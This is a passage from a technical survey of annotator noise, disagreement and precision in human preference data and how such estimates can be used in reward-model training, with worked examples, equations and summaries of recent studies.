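| The same annotators rate every response twice | Severity (0.2) and noise (0.4) | Taste and reading (0.4) |

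PRISM is close to the first row and HelpSteer2 to the second. With comparisons, severity cancels, but the other three sources remain.

Repeated ratings can't distinguish a stable taste from a consistent interpretation of the prompt. To tell them apart, researchers could ask annotators how they understood the prompt, or clarify it and collect new ratings. Features of the responses can also help, because someone who dislikes long answers will probably dislike them on many prompts, while a misunderstanding about Mercury affects only one.

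*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) used the design in the third row. Eight language models summarised the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers each rated all eight summaries of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. Annotator identity accounted for 29.1% of the random variation, since the three speakers' mean ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Interactions between annotators and sentences accounted for 22.9%, and the sentences themselves for 7.3%. The residual 32.6% combines within-annotator noise with tastes for particular summaries, because each annotator rated each summary only once.

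The annotators' tastes differed partly on length. One annotator's ratings rose by 0.33 points per additional emoji, while another's showed no significant change. Dropping one annotator changed which model ranked first in two of three cases.

Sadab and Sakhawat also calculated how reliable the ranking of the models would be with more data. Their design scored 0.34 on an index where 1 is perfect. With the same sentences, it would take 27 annotators to reach the conventional standard of 0.8. Three annotators could never reach it, however many sentences they rated, because an annotator's preference for one model doesn't average out over sentences. Reward modelling has the same problem if a few annotators label very many prompts, because additional labels teach the reward model those annotators' tastes more exactly.

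Leaving severity out of the analysis can also produce false findings about groups. *Who and What?* (2026) repeated an analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset that records annotators' demographics. When it adjusted only for items, the ratings of several racial and gender groups differed significantly from the baseline. Adding a severity term for each annotator left the differences almost the same size but more than tripled their standard errors, and none was still significant. Many ratings from one person are still evidence about only one member of a group. The same caution applies to scales, since a group can appear noisy because of one or two of its members.

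AI judges make the fourth design easy to run. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, three AI judges each scored 1,200 responses three times. Differences between responses accounted for 67% of the variance. Of the remainder, 46% came from judges changing their own scores when asked again, and about half came from differences between judges, including their reactions to particular responses. Combining three scores from one judge therefore addresses only about half of the noise.

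### Mixed-effects location-scale models

The earlier ordinal model with random effects for annotators suits these designs. It is a mixed-effects location-scale model, in which each person has a random location, b_a, and a random scale, exp(u_a). *A mixed ordinal location scale model for analysis of ecological momentary assessment* (Hedeker, Demirtas and Mermelstein, 2009) developed a version for ordered answers and applied it to a study of adolescent smoking with many measurements per participant. *Variable Selection in Mixed‐Effects Location‐Scale and Location‐Shift Models* (Berger and Iannario, 2026) explains that the random location represents differences between clusters of observations (here, between people) and the random scale represents variation within them.

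The two random effects can be correlated, so the model can represent, for example, a population in which lenient people are also less consistent. Hedeker and colleagues also let covariates change the variance of b_a.

Applying this model to annotators changes the meaning of the random scale. When a participant answers the same question on many occasions, u_a describes how much their answers vary over time. Annotators usually rate a different response each time, so their scale also includes variation from taste and reading unless the model has a term for these. In the example above, it would reflect a variance of 0.8, twice the within-annotator noise.

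With repeat ratings, the analyst can add a random effect c_ai for each combination of annotator and response:

$$P(Y_{ait} \le k) = F\!\left(\frac{\theta_k - \mu_i - b_a - c_{ai}}{\exp(u_a)}\right)$$

Here c_ai is the sum of taste and reading, and exp(u_a) is the within-annotator scale. If each combination of a and i occurs only once, separating c_ai from the noise depends almost entirely on the assumed shapes of their distributions. Repeats remove this dependence. The analyst could then let the variance of c_ai and the within-annotator scale each depend on features of the prompt. Prompts on which people hold firm but different views would raise the variance of c_ai, and prompts on which individuals can't make up their minds would raise the within-annotator scale.

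### One wide group or two opposed camps

A single σ describes how far judgements lie from the centre but says nothing about whether they form groups. Take a response with a location of 0 and the thresholds used earlier, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. In one case, all annotators belong to a single group with a scale of 1.5. In the other, half of them have a location of −1 and half a location of 1, and everyone has a scale of 1. With normal errors, the ratings have these probabilities:

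| Annotators | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wide group | .16 | .21 | .26 | .21 | .16 |
| Two camps | .16 | .22 | .24 | .22 | .16 |

Distinguishing these from the ratings alone would take thousands of ratings of the same response. Camps further apart are easier to detect. With locations of −2 and 2, about 35% of the ratings are 1s, 35% are 5s and only 6% are 3s, a pattern that no normal distribution can produce with these thresholds. A few dozen ratings would reveal the gap in the middle, but the three to five per response in HelpSteer2 would not.

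Repeat ratings separate the first two cases much sooner. If the wide group's spread is all within-annotator noise, one person's repeated judgements have a latent variance of 2.25. With the two camps, that variance is 1, because people stay on their own side. Shared responses also help, because the same annotators may take the same side on many of them.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons. When a pair splits annotators 50:50, everyone may be indifferent, in which case people would repeat their own choice half of the time. Or each half of the annotators may prefer a different response and choose it with 90% probability, in which case people would repeat their choice 82% of the time.

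### Why annotators disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang and colleagues examined the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by reading the responses. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which everyone chose a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement was low in both datasets, with a weighted κ of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The two datasets aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences in HelpSteer2 from separate ratings of the two responses.

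The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of divergence from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check how well they agreed. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
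| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. In one underspecified prompt, the user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

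The study shows that most diverging pairs offer a sensible reason to disagree, but it is weaker evidence that this reason caused the disagreement. The coders inferred causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. Their list has no category for annotator carelessness, and "errors" refers to mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant. If one response is much longer than the other, a misclick could be coded as a disagreement about verbosity. Agreement between the coders was moderate (κ of 0.59 and 0.58), and with 50 to 100 pairs, a frequency of 38% has a margin of error of 10 to 13 percentage points. Measuring how much of the disagreement is noise would require asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again.

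### How often do annotators agree with themselves?

A few recent studies have repeat labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where only one answer in each pair drew on personal memories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs, or 68%. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if people chose their favoured response 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

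Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs with a strong preference. A model of graded comparisons would predict a difference in this direction, but with 46 and 29 pairs it could be due to chance. Because people judged their own queries, the repeats measure within-annotator noise but can't be compared with disagreement between people.

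*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 44 unplanned repeats in PRISM, in which a participant rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper attributes 25 of the cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report, and another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one like a genuine but unsettled view. Because the sample includes only gaps of at least 15 points, these counts describe the kinds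 of large inconsistency in PRISM, not how common inconsistency is.

Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Annotators who were more consistent than average gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the rest, on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Filtering out noisy annotators can therefore change the average judgement as well as its precision. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The correlation between b_a and u_a in a mixed-effects model is designed to represent such a link, but it doesn't identify the cause.

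Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate the objection that a richer noise model, with parameters for annotators and items, could handle all this. They accept that such models are available but argue that a single noise scale combines different problems. A score given without any preference contains no information about values, while a preference that depends on wording contains some. They also point out that repeated ratings can't detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That annotator will pass any consistency test while measuring something other than what the developer intended.

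Repeats can also overstate noise, because annotators learn. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people identify persuasion techniques in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks on others, and then labelled the original 30 again. Krippendorff's α (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.442 between a person's first and second labels and 0.319 between different people in the first round. If chance agreement was similar in the two calculations, people disagreed with their earlier selves about four-fifths as much as they disagreed with others. But some of the changes were improvements. Experts listed an average of 3.3 possible consequences of giving in to the persuasion in the second round, up from 2.3 in the first. Repeats can also understate noise, because a person who remembers an earlier answer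 may repeat it.

Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset that comes closer to separating ambiguity from noise. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explained their choices. Two months later, the annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus as errors, the log-odds of an error varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When they instead counted labels that the annotator later rejected, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 between items).

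Annotators had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus on ambiguous items, yet they were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on them. This suggests that ambiguity led annotators to different stable readings more than it made them waver. But Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations themselves, which may have produced part of both results. Four annotators are also too few to say much about annotators in general.

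### How firm dissent can look like noise

A model that gives annotators a common reward has to treat stable disagreement as low precision. Suppose the more accurate response is the shorter one in half of the pairs and the longer one in the other half. The majority of annotators choose the more accurate response with log-odds of 1 in both cases. A minority care a little about accuracy and a lot about brevity, so their log-odds of choosing it are 2 when it is shorter and −1 when it is longer.

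Now fix the reward at the majority's values, so that every pair has a reward gap of 1, and estimate a precision for the minority. The minority chooses the more accurate response 88% of the time in the first kind of pair and 27% of the time in the second. Because the gap is the same in both, the model must predict the same probability for both, and maximum likelihood sets it to the average:

$$\frac{0.881 + 0.269}{2} = 0.575, \qquad s = \log\frac{0.575}{0.425} \approx 0.30$$

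The majority's precision is 1, so the minority appears less than a third as precise. If the developer weights labels by precision, the minority's preference for brevity will have little influence on the reward model.

Having annotators label the same pairs twice reveals the mistake. A person who chooses a response with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the minority, this is 79% in the first kind of pair and 61% in the second, or about 70% overall. An annotator whose precision really was 0.30 would repeat a choice only 51% of the time. The majority's rate is 61%, so the annotators estimated to be the noisiest are actually the most consistent. About 50 repeated pairs would normally be enough to tell 70% from 51%.

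An analyst could also find the error without repeats by comparing the minority's choices on the two kinds of pair. The model predicts 57% for both, but the actual rates are 88% and 27%. However, the analyst would have to suspect that length matters. Repeats give a warning whatever the cause, though they don't show whether the minority has a legitimate taste for brevity or has misread instructions that asked for thorough answers.

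### Pooling as an average and as a vote

Suppose the developer instead pools everyone's labels and fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If the minority in the example makes up a quarter of the annotators, the pooled labels favour the more accurate response in 77% of the first kind of pair and 62% of the second. The model then estimates gaps of 1.20 and 0.47, so the minority's labels make the reward model favour short answers more than the majority does.

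One good argument for this result is that the fitted probabilities predict what a randomly chosen annotator would prefer. If users resemble annotators, a developer who must give everyone the same model has reason to care about that prediction. Pooling also gives each label equal weight and doesn't require anyone to decide which dissenters are mistaken.

The objection to pooling is that it applies a voting rule nobody chose. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that developers should combine people's preferences by an explicit procedure that others can inspect and dispute. She cites a proof by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that standard reward learning in effect uses the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

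Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes a mistake. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the reward model will rank B first, even though most annotators prefer A. If the developer leaves C out, A comes first, so the order of A and B depends on which other responses the developer includes. One can defend ranking B first because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. But that is a judgement about fairness, and here it follows from the choice of loss function without anyone having discussed it.

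Freedman's alternative is to learn a separate reward model for each annotator and let a "jury" of these models vote on possible responses. In tests with simulated annotators, the voting rule and the make-up of the jury could substantially change the outcome. Someone still has to choose both, but an explicit procedure lets people see who chose them.

Sometimes no reward function fits the pooled preferences, even though every annotator is consistent. If three equally large groups rank the responses from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model can't score A above B, B above C and C above A, so its best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, as if the annotators chose at random.

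Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* how such cycles limit a reward model. They divide its avoidable loss (the loss beyond that of a model that knows the pooled probabilities) into two parts. The first arises when the model's internal representation does not distinguish responses that people judge differently. The second, the "agreement cost", arises when no single reward fits the pooled preferences that the representation can distinguish. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it reveals more cycles. In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total avoidable loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

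How much this matters depends on how people's preferences are distributed and how developers collect labels. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. They also cite a proof that RLHF respects majority preferences between pairs if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Where cycles occur, collecting more labels or training a larger reward model won't remove the loss of agreement they cause. A location-scale model with one shared reward would count that loss as part of the annotators' noise.

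## How could scale estimates enter reward-model training?

A developer can use estimates of annotator noise to change the loss, change the labels or choose what to label next. Given the same noisy labels, some of these uses make the fitted reward gap larger and others make it smaller. In the table, Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, s_a is the precision of annotator a, and Λ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}) is the logistic function.

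| Option | What the reward model trains on |
|---|---|
| Joint fitting | $\log(1+e^{-s_a\Delta})$, learning the rewards and every $s_a$ together |
| Weighted labels | $w_a\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, with $w_a$ from an earlier fit |
| Location targets | $(r(x,y)-\hat\mu)^2/v$, where $\hat\mu$ is a fitted location and $v$ its sampling variance |
| Softened labels | $-t\log\Lambda(\Delta)-(1-t)\log\Lambda(-\Delta)$, with $t$ between 0 and 1 |
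| Filtering | The ordinary loss, without the noisiest labels |
| Relabelling | The ordinary loss, with extra labels where they help most |

The developer can also estimate precisions in a first stage and then use them as fixed numbers in the joint-fitting loss.

### Learning rewards and precisions together

Liu, Lu and Sun alternate between gradient steps on the rewards and on the precisions, holding one fixed while updating the other. When rewards are linear in fixed features, each of these subproblems is convex, but the joint problem is not. The search can therefore end at a poor solution, and their proof of convergence assumes a starting point near the true values.

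For ratings, joint fitting means putting the reward model's output in place of the location in the ordinal model. If annotator a gives a response the rating k, the loss is

$$-\log\!\left[F\!\left(\frac{\theta_k - r(x,y) - b_a}{\sigma_a}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{\theta_{k-1} - r(x,y) - b_a}{\sigma_a}\right)\right]$$

This would be the most direct use of a location-scale model in reward learning, but no published study appears to have trained a reward model on human ratings this way.

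When rewards and precisions are fitted jointly, errors in either can distort the other. Khorasani and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting their prompt scales first and freezing them before the final training run. They also keep every scale between ½ and 2. Even so, they show that a fit can give different scales to two prompts with identical data, because giving both the same scale may not even be a local optimum. Variation in fitted scales is therefore weak evidence that the noise varies.

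### How much a label counts

The gradient of the scaled Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the reward gap is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -s\,\big(1-\Lambda(s\Delta)\big)$$

When the reward gap between two responses is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to that gap has size s/2, where s is the annotator's precision. A label from an annotator with a precision of 2 therefore produces a gradient four times as large as one from an annotator with a precision of 0.5. When the model already puts a gap of 2 between the responses, a contradicting label produces a gradient of size 1.96 if it comes from the more precise annotator and 0.37 if it comes from the other.

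The information in a label, which determines how quickly the estimate of the gap improves, depends on the square of the precision:

$$I = s^2\,p(1-p), \qquad p = \Lambda(s\Delta)$$

One factor of s comes from the stronger pull, and the other from a precise annotator's choices responding more strongly to a change in the gap. At a gap of zero, p is ½ for every annotator, so the information per label is 1 for s = 2 and 0.0625 for s = 0.5, and one label from the more precise annotator is as informative as 16 from the other.

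| True gap | Information, s = 2 | Information, s = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.059 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.26 |

At a gap of 3, the careless annotator's labels are more informative about the size of the gap. The careful annotator almost always picks the better response, so those labels hardly distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 4, while the careless annotator's error rate still changes with the gap. For finding out which response is better, the careful annotator is preferable at any gap.

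The algorithm of Shejole and colleagues weights comparisons in the same way. Each update of the rewards solves a weighted least-squares problem in which a comparison's weight is the annotator's squared competence times a factor that equals ¼ at a gap of zero. Because the competence is squared, an annotator at −1, who reliably picks the worse response, counts as much as one at 1, but the model reverses that annotator's labels.

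Suppose two annotators with precision s = 2 choose response A and two with s = 0.5 choose B. The ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap is 0 because the vote is tied. Including the precisions in the loss changes the estimate to 0.86 in favour of A.

Multiplying the ordinary loss by a weight is only a rough substitute. Weighting by precision gives the correct gradient when the gap is zero, but in this example it gives an estimate of 1.39. Weighting by squared precision, which looks natural given the information formula, gives 2.77.

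### When does the correction change the answer?

Suppose half of the annotators have a precision of 2 and half a precision of 0.5, and the developer assigns them to pairs at random. At a true gap of 1, the two groups choose the better response 88% and 62% of the time, respectively. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fits the average, 75%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.11. At a true gap of 3, the average is 91% and the log-odds are 2.28.

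The larger gap is still larger after fitting, but only about twice the smaller one instead of three times. The order stays the same for any mixture of positive precisions, because every annotator's chance of picking the better response rises with the gap, so the average rises too. However, the fitted gaps are no longer additive. If four responses have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, comparisons between neighbours imply a total difference of 3.32 between the first and the last, while direct comparisons imply 2.28. No set of rewards fits both, so the fitted rewards are a compromise between them.

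Weighting each label by its annotator's precision raises the two fitted gaps to 1.58 and 3.22 but leaves their ratio at about 2. Putting the precisions inside the logistic function recovers the true gaps of 1 and 3.

Non-random assignment can do more harm. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. Careful annotators (s = 2) compare only A with B, a gap of 1, and careless ones (s = 0.5) compare only C with B, a gap of 2. The log-odds are then 2 for A over B and 1 for C over B, so the order of the gaps reverses. The better response still wins within each pair, but the pooled model, with B at 0, scores A at 2 and C at 1, and so ranks A above C even though C is better.

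Reward models connect pairs through shared features, even when no response appears in more than one pair. If careful annotators mostly see pairs that differ in accuracy and careless ones see pairs that differ in tone, the model will overvalue accuracy relative to tone. Projects that give each domain its own specialists, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, could introduce this bias.

Weighting the labels doesn't correct the reversal. All the labels on A and B have one weight and all those on C and B have another, so the weights change how much each pair counts in the loss but not the log-odds that fit it best. Putting precisions inside the logistic function does correct it, because the log-odds of 2 and 1 are then divided by precisions of 2 and 0.5, which gives reward differences of 1 and 2. The precisions have to be estimated from other data, though, because the two groups share no pairs here.

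### What a first stage can pass on

An annotator's estimated parameters can be reused when the same person labels the next batch. HelpSteer2 has about 64 ratings per annotator. If the latent impressions were visible and the true qualities known, 64 ratings would give a 95% interval for the annotator's scale of 0.85 to 1.21 times the estimate. Actual ratings would give a wider interval, but it would still be narrow enough to distinguish a careful annotator from a very erratic one.

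A response's own scale is much harder to estimate. With three visible impressions, the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimated scale, and with five it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times. If log-scales vary between responses with a standard deviation of 0.3, the value used earlier for annotators, shrinkage would give a response's own three ratings a weight of about 18% and the average over all responses the other 82%. The estimate also does not carry over to new responses.

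Binary comparisons are even less informative about individual items. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider someone who knows the true rewards and must decide from a single label whether the annotator reported the preference or its reverse. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|\Delta|}}$$

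which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. To find every reversed label among n comparisons, the gaps have to grow roughly in line with log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons. Few pairs of plausible responses are that far apart.

A first stage can also pass on other annotator parameters. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) takes a trained reward model and fits a straight line relating its scores to each PRISM participant's ratings. The intercept reflects severity, and the slope reflects how widely the person spreads ratings over the slider. Separate lines overfit when someone has given few ratings, so *PEBS* shrinks each line towards the average with the weight τ²/(τ² + v) explained earlier. The intercept and slope correct for response style, which precision weights would treat as noise, but they don't measure noise.

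Precision can also vary with the situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites methods that adjust it for the type of feedback, the annotator's expertise or the estimated difficulty of the comparison, using signals such as clicks and time spent. With such information, a first stage can predict a scale for an item that has only one label.

### Fitted locations as targets

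A first stage fitted to ratings also produces a location for each response. Training on locations instead of mean ratings removes the distortions caused by differences in annotators' severity and by noise, which shifts means near the ends of the rating scale. The reward model can then minimise squared error, with each response's squared error divided by the variance of its location estimate. If annotators' impressions could be observed directly, a response rated by three annotators with a scale of 1 would have a variance of 0.33, and a response rated by three annotators with a scale of 2 would have a variance of 1.33, so the first response would count four times as much.

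The weakness is again the small number of ratings per response. A response whose only ratings are three 5s has no finite maximum-likelihood location, since the likelihood keeps rising as the location increases. Strong language models will produce many such responses. Shrinkage gives a finite value, but it pulls locations with little data towards the average, so a reward model that treats them as ordinary targets underestimates the differences between responses. The ordinal loss given above avoids this because it trains the reward model directly on the ratings, and the reward model then pools information across responses.

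### Softened labels

An ordinary label sets the probability that the chosen response wins to 1. A softened label sets it to a lower probability t, and the loss is lowest when the reward gap equals log(t/(1 − t)). If t is the share of votes for the chosen response, this gap is 1.10 for three votes out of four and infinite for four out of four, so disagreement among annotators makes the target gap smaller. Fang and colleagues observed this in trained models, where vote shares produced smaller gaps than majority labels did.

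Softening labels to allow for noise shrinks the estimated reward gap, whereas a precision below 1 inside the loss enlarges it. Suppose that annotators with a precision of 0.5 choose the better response 73% of the time. Without any adjustment, that share implies a gap of 1. Softening the labels by assuming that 10% are reversed reduces the gap to about 0.8. Including the precision in the loss instead raises it to 2, because annotators this noisy would reach 73% only if the true gap were that large.

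A developer without several votes per pair can take t from a model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders and averaged the gaps they assigned to each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average gap contradicted the label. In one such pair, the label favoured "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice on studying for a test. Their method then trains a new model with t = Λ(average gap), which in effect trains it to reproduce the average of the first ten.

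As a check, they had GPT-4 label held-out pairs. It agreed with 96% of the human labels in the group with the largest average gaps, 54% where the gap was close to zero and 16% where it was most negative. So the gaps contain information about label quality, at least as judged by GPT-4. But GPT-4 may have the same preferences as the majority, and would then also mark a reasonable minority choice as an error.

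Luo and colleagues learn a reliability between 0 and 1 for each comparison, along with the policy. A value of 1 leaves the label as it is, ½ removes its influence and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps the value at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction disagrees strongly enough with the label. An annotator with unusual but firm preferences often disagrees with the model's predictions, so the method may train on the reverse of that person's labels.

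### Filtering

Filtering gives some labels a weight of zero. Dropping a careless annotator costs little when gaps are small, as the ratio of 16 shows. Dropping pairs because annotators disagree has a less obvious effect. If three annotators with equal precision judge a pair independently and the developer keeps it only when they are unanimous, the log-odds among the surviving labels are

$$\log\frac{p^3}{(1-p)^3} = 3\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

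The filter triples the apparent reward gap. If every pair has three votes, this only changes the unit of reward, but if some pairs have five, their gaps grow fivefold. Filtering also removes most of the evidence that some responses are about equally good.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combine filtering with weighting. Their first stage assumes that each pair has a true label (A, B or tie) and estimates how often each annotator reports each label, given the true one. They drop the pairs they infer to be ties and weight the rest by agreement, counting reliable annotators more. The weighting is gentle, since a pair on which annotators split evenly still gets a weight of ½ and no pair gets more than 1. Because the weight measures agreement rather than the amount of evidence, a pair with a single vote for A counts as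 much as one with five votes, all for A.

### Directing new labels

The developer can also leave the loss unchanged and pay for more labels where the scale estimates suggest they would help. The bound that Luo and colleagues derive supports this, because a second opinion provides information that no analysis of a single label can recover.

The pairs on which annotators disagree most are not the best ones to relabel. The table shows how often a majority vote identifies the response that most annotators prefer.

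| Chance that one label is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 1.8 points |
| 73% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.3 points |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 1.9 points |

Two extra labels help most in the middle row. When annotators are almost evenly split, finding the preferred response takes many more votes, and a mistake matters less because the two responses are almost equally popular. It may be better to send such a pair to a more precise annotator, or to have the same people judge it again to learn why they disagree.

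### Why the size of the reward matters

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly. If so, most of the corrections above are unnecessary whenever the learned rewards preserve the correct order. The argument holds for best-of-N sampling, in which the developer generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, because any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the winner unchanged. Their theory also assumes that annotators are more accurate on pairs with larger gaps. The non-random example violates this assumption, since accuracy falls from 88% at a gap of 1 to 73% at a gap of 2.

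Training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty does use the size of the reward. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^{r(x,y)/β}. If two responses start equally likely and their rewards differ by Δ, the odds of producing the better one rather than the other become e^{Δ/β}. With β = 0.5, the better response's probability within the pair is 88% for a gap of 1 and 98% for a gap of 2. In the non-random example, the prompt with the smaller true gap gets the larger fitted gap, so the policy moves further from its starting point where there is less to gain.

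Retuning β can undo a rescaling of the reward that is the same for every prompt, but not one that differs between prompts. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, where the reward gap is β times a difference in log-probability ratios, so any error in the gap directly affects the policy.

The effect of a scale estimate depends on where it enters the loss. Khorasani and colleagues train the policy so that the reward gap exceeds a margin, which depends on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. If the margin is 1 and the prompt's scale is 2, dividing only the reward gap by the scale raises the required gap to 2. Subtracting the margin before dividing keeps the required gap at 1 and makes the loss less sensitive to small departures from it. Dividing only the gap therefore pushes the policy harder on noisy prompts, which may not be what a developer expects from a noise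 correction.

Some training algorithms remove part of the problem. The original form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) takes the rewards of the responses sampled for a prompt, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. This cancels any rescaling of that prompt's rewards, but large gaps between them stay compressed relative to small ones.

A developer could overlook these effects because tests such as RewardBench check only the order of the rewards. Raj proves that a positive rescaling of rewards can't change these tests' results, although it changes the gradients in policy training.

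### Label noise and uncertainty about the reward

A large scale means that the next annotator's judgement is hard to predict. It doesn't mean that the reward is uncertain, because enough labels can determine the average of even very noisy judgements. For a gap near zero, the standard error after n labels is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,s^2/4}} = \frac{2}{s\sqrt n}$$

With a precision of 0.5, increasing the number of labels from 100 to 1,600 reduces the standard error from 0.4 to 0.1, but it doesn't make individual labels any more predictable.

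A developer can use either quantity to choose responses cautiously, but the resulting rules differ. Liu, Lu and Sun propose choosing the response with the highest lower confidence limit for its reward. As data accumulate, the limits converge to the rewards, and the rule comes to choose the same response as ordinary best-of-N. Fang and colleagues instead consider a low quantile of the judgements themselves, r + Φ⁻¹(q)σ, where q might be 0.1. This penalty stays the same however much data there is.

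Suppose response A has a location of 1.0 and a scale of 1.5, while B has 0.8 and 0.5. Their 10% quantiles are −0.92 and 0.16, so the quantile rule ranks B higher however many labels there are. If annotators' impressions were visible, the confidence rule would also rank B higher after four labels, when the lower 95% limits would be −0.23 for A and 0.39 for B. After 100 labels the limits would be 0.75 and 0.72, and the confidence rule would rank A higher.

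Which rule is better depends on why judgements of A vary so much. If some people strongly dislike A, the quantile rule protects them. If the variation comes from careless labelling, the rule penalises A for the annotators' mistakes.

Disagreement among reward models measures uncertainty about the reward, but only incompletely when they all learn from the same labels. It can be low where annotators are divided. In one pair that Wang, Zheng and colleagues describe, both responses ask the user a nearly identical question about running. Across ten models, the reward gap between the two responses averaged 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.22. In another pair, one response refuses to reveal a singer's home address and the other supplies one. The gap there averaged 9.16, with a standard deviation of 0.99. The models agreed more closely on the first pair, even though people would be more likely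 to split on it.

### Matching the option to the cause

The theory best supports using scale estimates to give careless annotators lower precision, preferably inside the logistic function. Removing them is cruder and harder to get right. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common measures of annotator reliability on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified 15% and 19% of annotators as spammers. Removing fewer than 5% of annotators worked best. With every measure, removing more moved the average label away from that of the genuine annotators, often because people who disagreed were removed.

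Most of the spammers in these datasets gave labels that looked like anyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat one answer, so their labels were less random than those of genuine annotators. An estimated scale could easily miss them. In the earlier five-category example, someone who rates everything 3 gets an estimated scale of about 1 if quality varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary annotator gets the same scale. With comparisons, however, someone who always picks the first response gets a precision near zero if the developer randomises the order.

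When a prompt is ambiguous, giving its labels less weight limits the effect of the noise, but only a clearer prompt addresses the cause. If real users will write equally vague prompts, the developer may prefer to keep the prompt and soften its labels, because a small reward gap then fairly represents how people will react.

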